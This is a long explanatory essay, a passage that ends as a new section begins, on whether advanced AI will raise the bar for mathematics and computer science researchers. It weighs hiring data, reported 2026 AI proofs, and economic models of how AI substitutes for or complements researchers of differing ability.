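# Will advanced AI raise the bar for computer science and mathematics researchers?

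## The claim and the jobs it concerns

Researchers in mathematics and computer science prove theorems, design algorithms, and build and test computing systems. Most hold a PhD and work for a university or a company. According to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) includes the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, among the problems solved in 2026 with substantial help from AI. In October that year, the AI company OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

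One forecast is that advanced AI will raise the bar, meaning the ability needed to get a research post, and that good but unexceptional researchers will fall below it.

### The argument

The reasoning has four steps.

1. AI takes over routine research: the natural extension of a known theorem, the experiment that anyone in the subfield could have run.
2. The work left for people is harder. They choose problems, invent frameworks and judge whether a result matters.
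3. AI carries out ideas quickly, so a few people who are very good at having them can do what once took a large group. Employers want fewer researchers, and better ones.
4. Mid-ranked researchers lose out. These are people with PhDs who do sound, publishable work but whom the strongest employers do not compete for.

*What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay by the mathematician Brett Wick published by Washington University in St. Louis, clearly states this view for mathematics. Wick expects the field to split. A small, highly funded group will select problems and invent frameworks, and its members will become more valuable because AI can execute their ideas immediately. Another group will teach and help non-mathematicians use mathematical thinking. He predicts that the group in between will shrink significantly but not disappear. A researcher in this group "publishes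 solid papers in a specialized subfield while teaching service courses", such as calculus for engineers.

According to Wick, taste, the judgement of which problems deserve the work, decides where researchers end up. The model case is David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 open problems. The list was one person's informed opinion, not derived from anything, and several of its problems were central to research programmes for decades.

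Wick offers an argument but no employment data. The essay describes AI as prone to correct results that hardly anyone wanted, which is hard to maintain now that AI has helped settle the Riemann hypothesis. A narrower point still holds, because the hypothesis was on Hilbert's list and so was a question that a person had chosen long before.

Step 2 is weak because work that is hard for AI is not necessarily hard for people. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician, said in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* that the top models over-explain the easy parts of a proof and rush through the difficult ones. If the work left for people is explaining proofs clearly, plenty of competent but unexceptional mathematicians can do it.

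Step 3 holds only if employers do not respond to cheaper research by buying a lot more of it, and if the best people keep an edge over the software. Daniel Litt, a professor at the University of Toronto, told The Washington Post of a worst case in which AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts. Litt thinks this is unlikely, but if it happened, even the best researchers would lose their jobs. The forecast therefore holds only if AI can replace researchers who do sound work but not the best ones.

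### Substitutes, complements and polarisation

Economists say AI substitutes for people when it lowers demand for their work, and complements them when it raises the value of their work. The same tool can do both. A program that proves technical lemmas substitutes for the junior colleague who used to prove them, and complements the senior colleague whose project now moves faster.

Mathematicians disagree about which effect will be stronger. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, which draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in the summer of 2026, reports opposing views from two new Fields medalists. Jacob Tsimerman was confident that AI would very shortly surpass professional mathematicians at what they currently do. Yu Deng expected AI to help mathematicians by filling in technical details while people came up with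 theories and frameworks, and he expected what counts as a detail to keep changing. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, calls the present arrangement "Centaur Math", in which people and AI are strongest together, but notes that the centaur phase in chess was short.

In effect, Wick forecasts that AI will complement researchers at the top of the profession and substitute for those in the middle. This resembles polarisation, in which jobs or pay grow at the top and bottom of a skill range while the middle shrinks. The resemblance is loose, though, because the number of jobs may not grow at either end. Wick's top group is small, and Wick expects the teaching to happen in smaller departments. Any growth would be in how much the top researchers are worth.

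### Three predictions that can come apart

The forecast combines three predictions: a higher hiring threshold, higher pay at the top, and fewer posts in the middle. Evidence for one is not evidence for all three, though people tend to treat it that way. For example, suppose an institute has ten research posts and a hundred applicants.

Next year two hundred people of similar quality apply. The institute still hires ten at the same pay, but the threshold for being hired has risen from the best one in ten applicants to the best one in twenty.

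Or suppose a hundred people apply and the same ten get the posts, but a rival's offer forces the institute to double the salary of the strongest. Pay at the top has risen, but nothing has changed for the other nine or for the applicants who were rejected. By themselves, the very large offers that AI companies have made to a few researchers are evidence only of this kind of rise in pay at the top.

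An institute could also close two of its ten ordinary posts in a year when twenty of its hundred would-be applicants, strong and weak alike, give up on research. It would then hire eight people out of eighty, which is still one in ten. The weakest of the eight would be about as able as the weakest hire before, so the threshold would stay the same despite the lost posts. Applicants may well leave in large numbers. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) found that 69.9% of the graduate students and postdocs who answered its question about staying in academic mathematics had become less likely to do so.

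The bar itself can rise in two senses. An absolute bar requires a candidate to be able to do a particular thing, such as find the error in an AI-written proof, no matter how many others can do it too. A rank bar requires a candidate to be among the best applicants, such as the top ten. If AI doubled every applicant's output, an institute that hires the top ten would hire the same people, but they would have to produce more to get in.

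AI creates an absolute bar of its own, since an employer has little reason to pay a person for work that software does as well for less. That bar is rising quickly. In February 2026, the blog Computational Complexity compared AI to an early-career graduate student in *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians*, and by August it was comparing AI to a pretty good PhD student. Forty-two fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society went further in a September open letter, quoted in Luckhurst's *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (2026), saying that in three months the leading models had gone from about the level of a strong student to solving open research questions.

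Tenure, the permanent appointment that academics compete for, works more like a rank bar. Western University's *Research and the commodification of intelligence* calls academics who do not yet have it "the squeezed middle". It argues that because they must do well relative to one another, the standard rises if the best-equipped can run far more AI than the rest, even where a university grants tenure to the same percentage as before. This argument depends heavily on unequal access to computing power. Where everyone has much the same tools, it is less clear that the order of candidates would change.

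### Academic posts

The usual academic route runs from a PhD to one or more postdocs (fixed-term research jobs), then to a tenure-track post and, after several years and a review, to tenure. Few people go straight from a PhD to the tenure track. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) surveys new PhDs about their plans. The 2024 figures in its *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* imply that about 7% of new PhDs in those fields had a tenure-track job waiting, while a third were going to a postdoc. In computing, its *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* implies a tenure-track share of just over 10%.

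Hiring committees read publications and recommendation letters and listen to talks. In mathematics, theorems have counted most. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, says theorem production has been the main measure of achievement for decades. Brune and van Erven, borrowing an idea from the mathematician Terence Tao, argue that careers, prizes and PhD programmes developed around rewarding correct proofs of hard results because such proofs were rare.

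A theorem is weaker evidence of its author's ability once AI can produce one. Harvard CMSA therefore urges departments to give explicit credit for exposition, for new questions and conjectures, and for formalisation, which means rewriting proofs so that a computer can check them. Etingof and Gerovitch want committees to rely more on talks and long mathematical conversations. Neither change raises the bar by itself, because a committee that spends a day talking with each candidate may rank them in a different order and still hire just as many.

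How many it can hire depends mostly on how many professors leave. Babasola, Adeyemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences*, put this into equations for the United States. Let *F* be the number of faculty, *a* the share who retire or quit in a year, and *C* the number of candidates, some fresh from a PhD and some from postdocs. Then the number of hires is

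*H* = min(*aF*, *C*).

When there are more candidates than vacancies, extra PhD graduates don't increase *H*; they accumulate in postdocs or leave. In the simulations, awarding more degrees mostly increased the number of people waiting in postdocs, and the long-run outcome depended mainly on how fast faculty left and how many people universities could hire.

That result is partly an assumption, because the equations cap hires at *aF*, so the number of faculty can never grow. The researchers also took their parameters from published sources or chose plausible values instead of fitting the model to hiring records. The model does capture well how much faster openings can change than total posts. For illustration, a system of 1,000 professors that loses 3% of them each year has 30 openings a year. If it stopped hiring, about half the professors would still be there after 23 years, but new PhDs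 would find no openings in the first year. An early effect of AI on academic jobs would therefore show up in the number of openings, while the total number of professors would barely have changed.

Real departments can shrink faster than that. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* followed a fixed group of computing departments and found 6.6% fewer assistant professors, 1.1% fewer associate professors and 5.4% fewer full professors. Yet departments expected to hire about 11.5% more assistant professors the following year, so the decline seems to be due more to people leaving than to universities wanting fewer professors.

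Teaching, grants and endowments fund these posts, and AI threatens the three to different degrees. At most universities, Wick writes, a mathematics department justifies its size mainly by teaching undergraduates from other departments. This is a second reason to predict fewer middle posts, separate from AI's ability to prove theorems. If AI tutors cut demand for calculus classes, sound researchers could lose their posts even if their research was as good as ever. Wick expects the funding case for a significant fraction of posts to weaken over 15 years. Etingof and Gerovitch are less worried, because universities still teach in person even though students have long had excellent texts and lectures online and, more recently, AI tutors. CRA reports that enrolment in computing departments is already falling, though AI may not be the cause, and that a drop in master's students is immediately reducing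 revenue.

Grants depend on politics. Two people pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that favoured moving money away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. Endowments are the steadiest of the three funding sources. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that donors gave this money specifically for academic mathematics, that universities generally cannot spend it on anything else, and that it supports a noticeable share of posts.

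### Industrial posts

Research hiring at companies is less stable. Companies open research posts when they expect the work to be profitable and close them when they no longer do, so the number of posts can change sharply within a year. They consider publications too, but they usually add technical interviews and look for skills that fit something they want to build. Comparing the NCSES figures for 2024 with its mathematics and computing tables for 2023 gives a sense of how quickly this market changes.

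| Plans of new US PhDs | Mathematics and statistics, 2023 | Mathematics and statistics, 2024 | Computing, 2023 | Computing, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to a postdoc | 33.4% | 33.5% | 16.0% | 19.6% |
| Going to another job | 44.1% | 38.3% | 62.0% | 56.5% |
| Still looking for work or study | 20.4% | 26.4% | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| Academic share of the other jobs | 29.4% | 40.7% | 22.3% | 30.3% |

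Among the mathematicians and statisticians with a job other than a postdoc, industry's share fell from 60.8% in 2023 to 47.6% in 2024. That works out to a drop of a third, from about 500 people with an industrial job waiting to about 330, while the share going to postdocs hardly changed. AI that could do research was not the cause. Computational Complexity said in February 2026 that AI had still not proved a new theorem just a few months earlier. Swings of this size are ordinary in industry, so it is risky to attribute a single bad year to AI.

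The two fields also depend on the two markets to different degrees. Among 2024 graduates with a job other than a postdoc, 63.0% of those in computing were going to industry, compared with 47.6% of those in mathematics and statistics. Teaching would be the main activity for 32.1% of the mathematics and statistics group and 16.9% of the computing group. Mid-ranked mathematicians are therefore more exposed to a fall in demand for teaching, and mid-ranked computer scientists to a change in how much companies value research.

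Etingof and Gerovitch take comfort in the excellent job prospects that mathematics PhDs have historically had outside academia. Those prospects also affect academic hiring, because people who cannot find a job in industry may keep competing for university jobs. If companies hire fewer PhDs while the number of academic openings stays the same, the rank bar in universities rises even if no university decides to raise it.

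## Which research questions stay with people

Whether employers keep paying for research posts depends on what people can still do better than AI. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents a small economic model in which a manager divides questions between ordinary workers, top researchers and AI according to how far each question lies from existing knowledge. In the model, much as Wick forecast, AI takes over the ordinary workers' questions and the top researchers move to the ones furthest from existing knowledge. But they keep that work only while they outperform AI, and by late 2026 it was no longer safe to assume they would.

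### How the model works

In this model, research questions lie along a line, and only the one in the middle has been answered. Every other question is at some distance *d* from it, up to 0.5. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so the known answer is a good guide to nearby questions but becomes less reliable as *d* grows. The true answers follow a random path called Brownian motion, so the variance of a guess equals *d*.

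A routine worker guesses from the known answer. The guess is worth 1 − *d*/*q*, where *d* is the question's distance from the known answer and *q* is the amount of uncertainty at which a guess becomes useless. Its value falls steadily from almost 1 right beside the known answer to 0 at *d* = *q*. Past that point, a routine worker does better to give no answer.

A top researcher, whom the paper calls a genius, works the answer out from scratch. Agrawal and colleagues have in mind the mathematician John von Neumann, who in a well-known anecdote was given a puzzle about a fly shuttling between two approaching bicycles and solved it by summing the infinite series instead of using an easy trick. A top researcher's answer is always exact, but the effort grows with the square of the distance *d*, so the answer is worth 1 − η*d*², where η (the Greek letter eta) determines how much the effort subtracts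 from the answer's value.

AI works from scratch too, and its answers are worth 1 − η_AI·*d*². The paper assumes that AI is at best as efficient as a top researcher, so η_AI is never smaller than η.

Routine workers are plentiful and top researchers are scarce, so before AI the manager uses top researchers where they add the most. With *q* = 0.4 and η = 1, a routine worker's answer at a distance of 0.2 is worth 0.5 and a top researcher's is worth 0.96, a gain of 0.46. At 0.4, where a routine worker's answer is worth nothing, the gain is 0.84. At 0.5 it falls to 0.75 because the question takes more effort. The manager therefore assigns top researchers first to questions near the limit of what routine workers can do, and many of the most distant questions go unanswered.

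Then AI arrives in unlimited supply. In the short run, contracts and habit keep routine workers where they are. AI answers questions that nobody had time for and takes over the nearer part of the top researchers' work. The top researchers move to the far end of the range they already covered, because their lead over AI, (η_AI − η)*d*², grows with distance. The paper's summary makes a stronger claim, that they take the most distant questions of all. Routine workers lose nothing at this stage, so steady employment in the first years of capable AI would not be evidence against the long-run result.

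In the long run the manager reassigns everyone. AI's answer beats a routine worker's whenever η_AI·*d*² is less than *d*/*q*, which is the same as *d* < 1/(η_AI·*q*). If that covers every question up to *q*, routine workers have nothing left to do. The condition for displacing them completely is

η_AI ≤ 1/*q*².

With *q* = 0.4, the right-hand side is 6.25, so AI can cost more than six times as much as a top researcher at every distance and still replace all the routine workers.

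### The example at three levels of AI

| Distance *d* | Routine worker | Top researcher (η = 1) | AI at η_AI = 8 | AI at η_AI = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.84 | below 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | no answer | 0.75 | below 0 | 0.25 |

At η_AI = 8, routine workers keep only the questions between *d* = 0.3125 and *d* = 0.4, except any that the top researchers take. That is about 22% of the questions they could answer before, but less than 5% of the value, because these are the questions they answer worst. They keep their hardest questions and lose their easiest because working from scratch takes almost no resources close to the known answer, whereas a guess loses value as soon as a question moves away from it.

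This niche depends on how effort grows with distance. Agrawal and colleagues say their broad conclusions would still hold if effort grew in proportion to distance instead of to its square. But the niche would disappear, because AI would then beat routine workers either at every distance or at none.

Weak AI also has little effect on which questions top researchers add most to. At η_AI = 8, AI's answers are worth nothing beyond about *d* = 0.354, so top researchers still add most at *d* = 0.4, as they did before AI. The claim that they specialise in the furthest questions holds only if AI is good enough to compete with them around that distance.

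At η_AI = 3, routine workers keep nothing, and the best people lead AI by 2*d*², where *d* is the distance. That lead is 0.08 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.5 at the far edge. This is the future Wick describes. At η_AI = 1, the lead is zero at every distance, so the manager has no reason to give any question to a top researcher instead of AI.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out wages and assigns each question to whoever produces the most value on it, whatever they cost. It is therefore relevant to the prediction of fewer ordinary posts, but not to how much top researchers are paid. A lead of 0.5 might bring a top researcher an enormous salary or none, depending on how many others have the same lead and who is bidding for them.

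The model's assumption that AI is unlimited also matters, because a manager with scarce computing power might save it for the questions where it helps most and leave the rest to people. Replying to the model in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) argues that people become redundant only if AI can work without them, computing power exceeds the supply of problems, and new problems are expensive to set up.

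Mid-ranked researchers don't fit well into either human group. The paper's routine workers, such as paralegals and software developers who implement known algorithms, only apply existing knowledge. Someone who publishes sound new theorems creates knowledge, but less efficiently than the best researchers. A simple way to add this person to the model is to give them a higher η, say 2 compared with 1 for the best. At η_AI = 3, both still lead AI. When η_AI drops below 2, AI overtakes the mid-ranked researcher at every distance, while the best stay ahead. If η_AI fell below 1, which the paper rules out, AI would overtake the best as well.

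So the forecast holds only for a limited period, in this example while η_AI is between 1 and 2. How long this lasts depends on how fast AI improves and how far apart the two groups of people are. If AI keeps improving at the pace the Royal Society fellows described, the period could be very short.

The model also leaves out the work that Wick considers most important. Questions arrive on their own, so nobody has to choose them. The manager always knows how far away a question is and who should answer it, and AI never threatens the manager's job. An answer disappears once it has served its purpose, without bringing neighbouring questions any closer. In real research, results build on one another, which is much of why taste matters.

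### How large the gap is now

For problems with a precise statement and a proof that a computer can check, AI appears to have gone through the window already.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that its AI, Claude, had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day.

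Just over three months separated the failure from the proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo may have been close to a proof without AI, since Williams also describes his 900-page draft, which others are still working through. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready.

OpenAI's October 6 release is broader evidence than a single famous proof, which might reflect a lucky match between problem and method. The figure of more than 700 solutions counts papers, not problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 722 papers on 372 open problems. The release fully solved 63% of those problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That is a very high success rate for problems that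 specialists in each field had failed to solve.

The results were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average, which Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, costs between $100 and $1,000. For results like these, treating AI as unlimited is close to accurate. It is less realistic for the hardest problems. In September, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, in the case where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The computing cost at least $15 million, according to Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026).

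Theoretical computer science has changed as much as mathematics. Scott Aaronson, who works in the field at the University of Texas at Austin, listed the October results that mattered most to him in *The Mathocalypse* (2026):

- A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for a whole family of optimisation problems, even getting slightly closer to the best solution than a standard method does is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing.
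- A proof that random choices give no extra power to programs with very little memory, known as L = BPL.
- Algorithms that multiply whole numbers and compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, slightly faster than a limit that had stood since the 1960s.
- A solution to the unitary synthesis problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most people in the field expected.

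On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, hours apart. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains the question through two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The proofs show that the permanent, unlike the determinant, has no short arithmetic recipe, meaning that the length of any recipe must grow faster than every polynomial as the table grows. Researchers had considered this question a warm-up for P versus NP, the field's central open question, since the late 1970s.

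Even specialists at the top of the profession were not protected from this. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as the two had known each other. Aaronson thinks everyone who cared about solving crisply stated problems is now in the same position. He had already written on September 15 that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. In the same post, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), he declared human mathematicians "forevermore dethroned" as the planet's main provers of theorems.

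In July, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding problem in algebra, with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, writes that a few months earlier such a result could have secured a young mathematician a tenure-track job. A candidate who wants to stand out by solving a famous problem now has to find one that AI cannot solve first.

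Research that computers can't check looks quite different. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has been giving models its staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and grading the work by the standards it uses for people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published on October 26, reported that the leading models averaged 65% in the first round. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

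Hong found that the models' weaknesses were in research judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation and involve no theorem proving, so the findings may not apply to a mathematics department. The top score also rose by 17 points in about a month, which suggests that the remaining gap is temporary, if the two rounds are comparable.

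Epoch compared AI with the standard it expects of its employees, which a person can meet without being a star. The gap therefore protects competent professionals, not only the best. At proving theorems, however, AI has overtaken even the best. As of December 2026, the evidence puts AI outside the forecast's window at both kinds of work.

### How well anyone can forecast this

Forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved for much longer. Mowshowitz shows that predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, pointed to the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and still to 2035 just before the proof. According to Williams, Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams also reports that a panel of forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance to AI or anyone else solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. (Navier–Stokes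 and Riemann are two of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.) At a dinner on November 19, the day before news of the proof came, someone suggested that Riemann was still several years away, but Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls replying that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

Expectations have since reversed. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Within a week of the Riemann proof, the odds on prediction markets that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but he also thinks that 5% was too low and that the odds for 2029 and later are still too low.

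The forecasting errors before November all ran in the same direction, which is a reason to doubt any forecast that the best researchers will be safe for long. But those forecasts were about AI's ability to solve problems that people had already stated. There is no comparable record of forecasts about its ability to choose problems, partly because people don't agree on how to score that ability.

### Choosing problems and judging results

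The case for people therefore rests on taste, and much of it was written before the latest results. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), the mathematician David Bessis argued from an older idea that mathematics exists to produce understanding, and that theorems are only a means to it. One of his own best theorems takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. On this view, the contribution is setting up a subject so that its main facts become easy, and a machine that produces proofs within someone else's set-up leaves most of that work undone.

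The argument about value still stands, but AI no longer works only within other people's set-ups. In October, Moshkovitz read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and found that it introduced a strange new error-correcting code, unlike the ones specialists had been using. AI has also attempted problems that people did not assign to it. In August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a related bound by increasing the fraction of the function's zeros that mathematicians can prove satisfy the hypothesis. Supervisors try to teach PhD students to do the same, dropping a hopeless problem for a nearby one that is tractable and interesting. In September, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said Claude's work showed it could do "interesting mathematical research" and not only solve the specific problems people feed it (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026).

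The Riemann proof is a better recent example for the human side. In the announcement of November 20, which Mowshowitz reproduces at length, Alpöge says he decided to combine two very different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right analogue of that setting. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. If this account is right, a strong specialist's sense of direction mattered a great deal on the hardest problem in the field, even though he could not have finished the proof alone. Alpöge is also the kind of person the forecast expects to do well.

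Most of the October results needed no such guidance. OpenAI told reporters that they came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Someone had to assemble the list of 4,000 problems, but at these prices it is affordable to try them all, so taste in choosing among them matters less. Alpöge's contribution may therefore belong to a brief period when AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis only if someone pointed it in the right direction.

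Judging finished results may remain human work for longer. Moshkovitz complained in October that the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI help, made irrelevant citations to earlier work, and didn't explain how it got around known obstacles. She suspected a more natural proof might exist. Still, she could imagine a mathematical world that would be "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, where AI would check those ideas and carry them out. Her comments fit Epoch's November finding that models struggle to pick out what matters in their own work, and they support Wood's complaint that AI explains its proofs poorly.

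One defense of human choice does not require people to be better than AI at anything. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (December 4, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman argued that deciding which mathematics matters is a question of ownership. A theorem is important because people value it, so they can revise that value when proofs become easy to produce, much as the price of gold would collapse if someone invented alchemy. AI can help them explore and evaluate the options, but it cannot decide what matters to them, however good its suggestions are. Unlike the other arguments, this one would hold even if η_AI fell far below η.

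Braverman's argument supports keeping a broad middle of the profession, rather than the small elite that Wick expects. He thinks a community can judge mathematics credibly only if plenty of people are actively doing it, and that a society run largely by machines needs mathematically trained people across government, industry and daily life. He also considers a broad profession cheap to maintain, since academic research mathematics in the United States employs only about 8,000 people. But he is describing what mathematicians should want, and someone else has to pay for it. A university could accept his whole argument and still decide that a smaller department can do the judging.

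## AI that works alone and AI that only advises

A department can shrink only so far and still do the judging, and the limit depends on how much of their time experts spend on problems other people couldn't solve. Economists study this with the knowledge hierarchy model, which Luis Garicano introduced in 2000. With AI added, the model gives a more mixed forecast than Wick's. A competent but unexceptional researcher may gain or lose, depending on how good AI is, whether it can work alone, and whether there are enough problems that someone will pay to solve.

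### How many workers one expert can support

In the model, workers attempt problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a solver, who knows more. PhD students and their supervisor are a reasonable picture of this. Suppose a worker solves a share *z* of problems alone, and each request for help takes the solver *h* times as long as a worker spends on a problem. Each worker then uses *h*(1 − *z*) of the solver's time, so a solver who does nothing else can support

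*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. With *h* = 0.2, workers who solve half their problems each take up a tenth of the solver's time, and one solver can support 10 of them. If a better tool raises *z* to 0.8, each worker takes up only 4% of the solver's time and the number rises to 25.

A project with 100 workers therefore needs four solvers instead of ten. This is the arithmetic behind the claim that a few very good people can do what once took a large group. But the employer could keep all ten solvers and run 250 workers, and the formula doesn't determine which it will choose.

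The formula also assumes that workers know when they have failed. AI that writes proofs in Lean meets this condition because Lean rejects faulty proofs. In most other research, a wrong answer can look like a right one. If the solver has to check every answer, each worker takes up *h* of the solver's time, however good the worker is, so one solver can support only 1/*h* workers, or 5 in this example. Work that is hard to read, as Moshkovitz complained the Unique Games proof was, also raises *h*. Even if workers know when they have failed, doubling *h* to 0.4 at *z* = 0.8 cuts the number of workers one solver can support from 25 to 12.5.

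### Adding AI to the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents to this model. People differ in *z*, but every AI agent solves the same share of problems, *z*_AI. There are more AI agents than people have time to work with, and more problems than people and AI together can attempt.

Autonomous AI can attempt problems as a worker or entirely alone, and it can also act as a solver. Advisory AI can only be a solver, so a person still has to attempt each problem. Ide and Talamàs call autonomous AI "basic" if it knows about as much as people who were workers before AI, and "advanced" if it knows about as much as people who were solvers.

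Their graphs use a population spread evenly from *z* = 0 to *z* = 1, with *h* = 0.5. Solving their equations for those values gives the wages below, where each solved problem is worth 1. A person at *z* = 0.8 solves 80% of problems alone and, because the population is evenly spread, ranks ahead of 80% of the field.

| Person's *z* | Before AI | Basic autonomous AI (*z*_AI = 0.425) | Advanced autonomous AI (*z*_AI = 0.85) | Advisory AI (*z*_AI = 0.85) |
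|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.65 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

If the population is everyone who does research in a field, including new PhD students, a mid-ranked researcher might be at about 0.8. Before AI, everyone above 0.76 is a solver, so this researcher only just qualifies.

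**Basic autonomous AI** raises this researcher's earnings by almost half, to about 1.30. By the formula, one solver can support about 3.5 AI agents at the 0.425 level. Each agent costs 0.425 and produces 0.8 with the researcher's help, so the researcher earns 3.5 × (0.8 − 0.425). Everyone above about 0.61 gains from this kind of AI.

The people below them are worse off, partly because AI competes with them and partly because the best solvers now spend their time on AI. Before AI, the weakest workers took their questions to someone at 0.76, but with basic AI they take them to someone at 0.53, who would previously have been a worker. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banking, where Beane and Anthony (2024) found that junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that once involved juniors. PhD students would suffer in the same way if their supervisors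 preferred to work with AI.

**Advanced autonomous AI** comes closest to Wick's forecast. AI at 0.85 is a cheap solver, so people just above the old threshold are no longer worth employing to answer questions. The threshold rises from 0.76 to 0.85, and the researcher at 0.8 goes back to routine work and earns 0.82 instead of 0.89. The least knowledgeable people gain because they get better help than before, and the most knowledgeable gain because the best person can support about 13 AI agents, each of which rarely needs help. People ranked between about 0.63 and 0.95 lose, and those exactly as good as AI lose the most, about 15%.

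**Advisory AI** helps the weakest most. Its advice is free, because AI that can't take on problems itself would otherwise go unused. Everyone below about 0.73 uses it and earns the same 0.85. The researcher at 0.8 earns almost the same as before, while the best person's wage falls from 1.58 to 1.24, because AI competes with them as an adviser but can't do their routine work. Experiments on AI assistance have often found similar levelling. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI, so Ide and Talamàs argue that any rule limiting AI's autonomy trades output for equality.

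Autonomous AI first raises a mid-ranked researcher's earnings and later lowers them. With these numbers, someone at 0.8 earns more than before AI until AI reaches about 0.74, and less for some range above that. As AI improves, the largest losses shift to higher-ranked researchers. With AI at 0.95, a person at 0.9 earns 0.92, compared with 1.14 before AI. If AI could solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable researchers would earn less than before AI.

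### Where research doesn't fit the model

The result that the best people always gain holds only when *h* is fairly low. Above a threshold, 0.75 in this example, getting help takes so much time that some people work entirely alone. Ide and Talamàs found in an earlier version of the paper that autonomous AI can harm the people at the top in that case. Much of pure mathematics may be like this, since explaining a problem to a colleague can take nearly as long as working on it.

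In the model, though, a mid-ranked mathematician who already works alone doesn't lose income when autonomous AI arrives. Anyone who works alone before AI earns exactly *z*, and with autonomous AI nobody earns less than *z*. The losses in the table are of the extra income, above *z*, that people used to earn by belonging to a team.

The model also puts all problems on a single scale of difficulty, so whoever can solve a hard problem can solve all the easier ones. AI's abilities are far more uneven. It may be advanced at proofs but, as Epoch's tests suggest, basic at research judgement, so a researcher who does both could gain from AI in one and lose from it in the other.

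The model also has no unemployment, because it always contains more problems than people and AI can attempt. It can predict that a solver will go back to routine work at lower pay, but not that a university will close the post. Wick's third prediction, that there will be fewer posts in the middle, therefore needs an argument beyond the model.

### When the problems run out

Garicano supplies that step by asking what happens when there is more computing power than the problems worth solving require. He describes three regimes, which differ in what is scarce and therefore in who gets paid.

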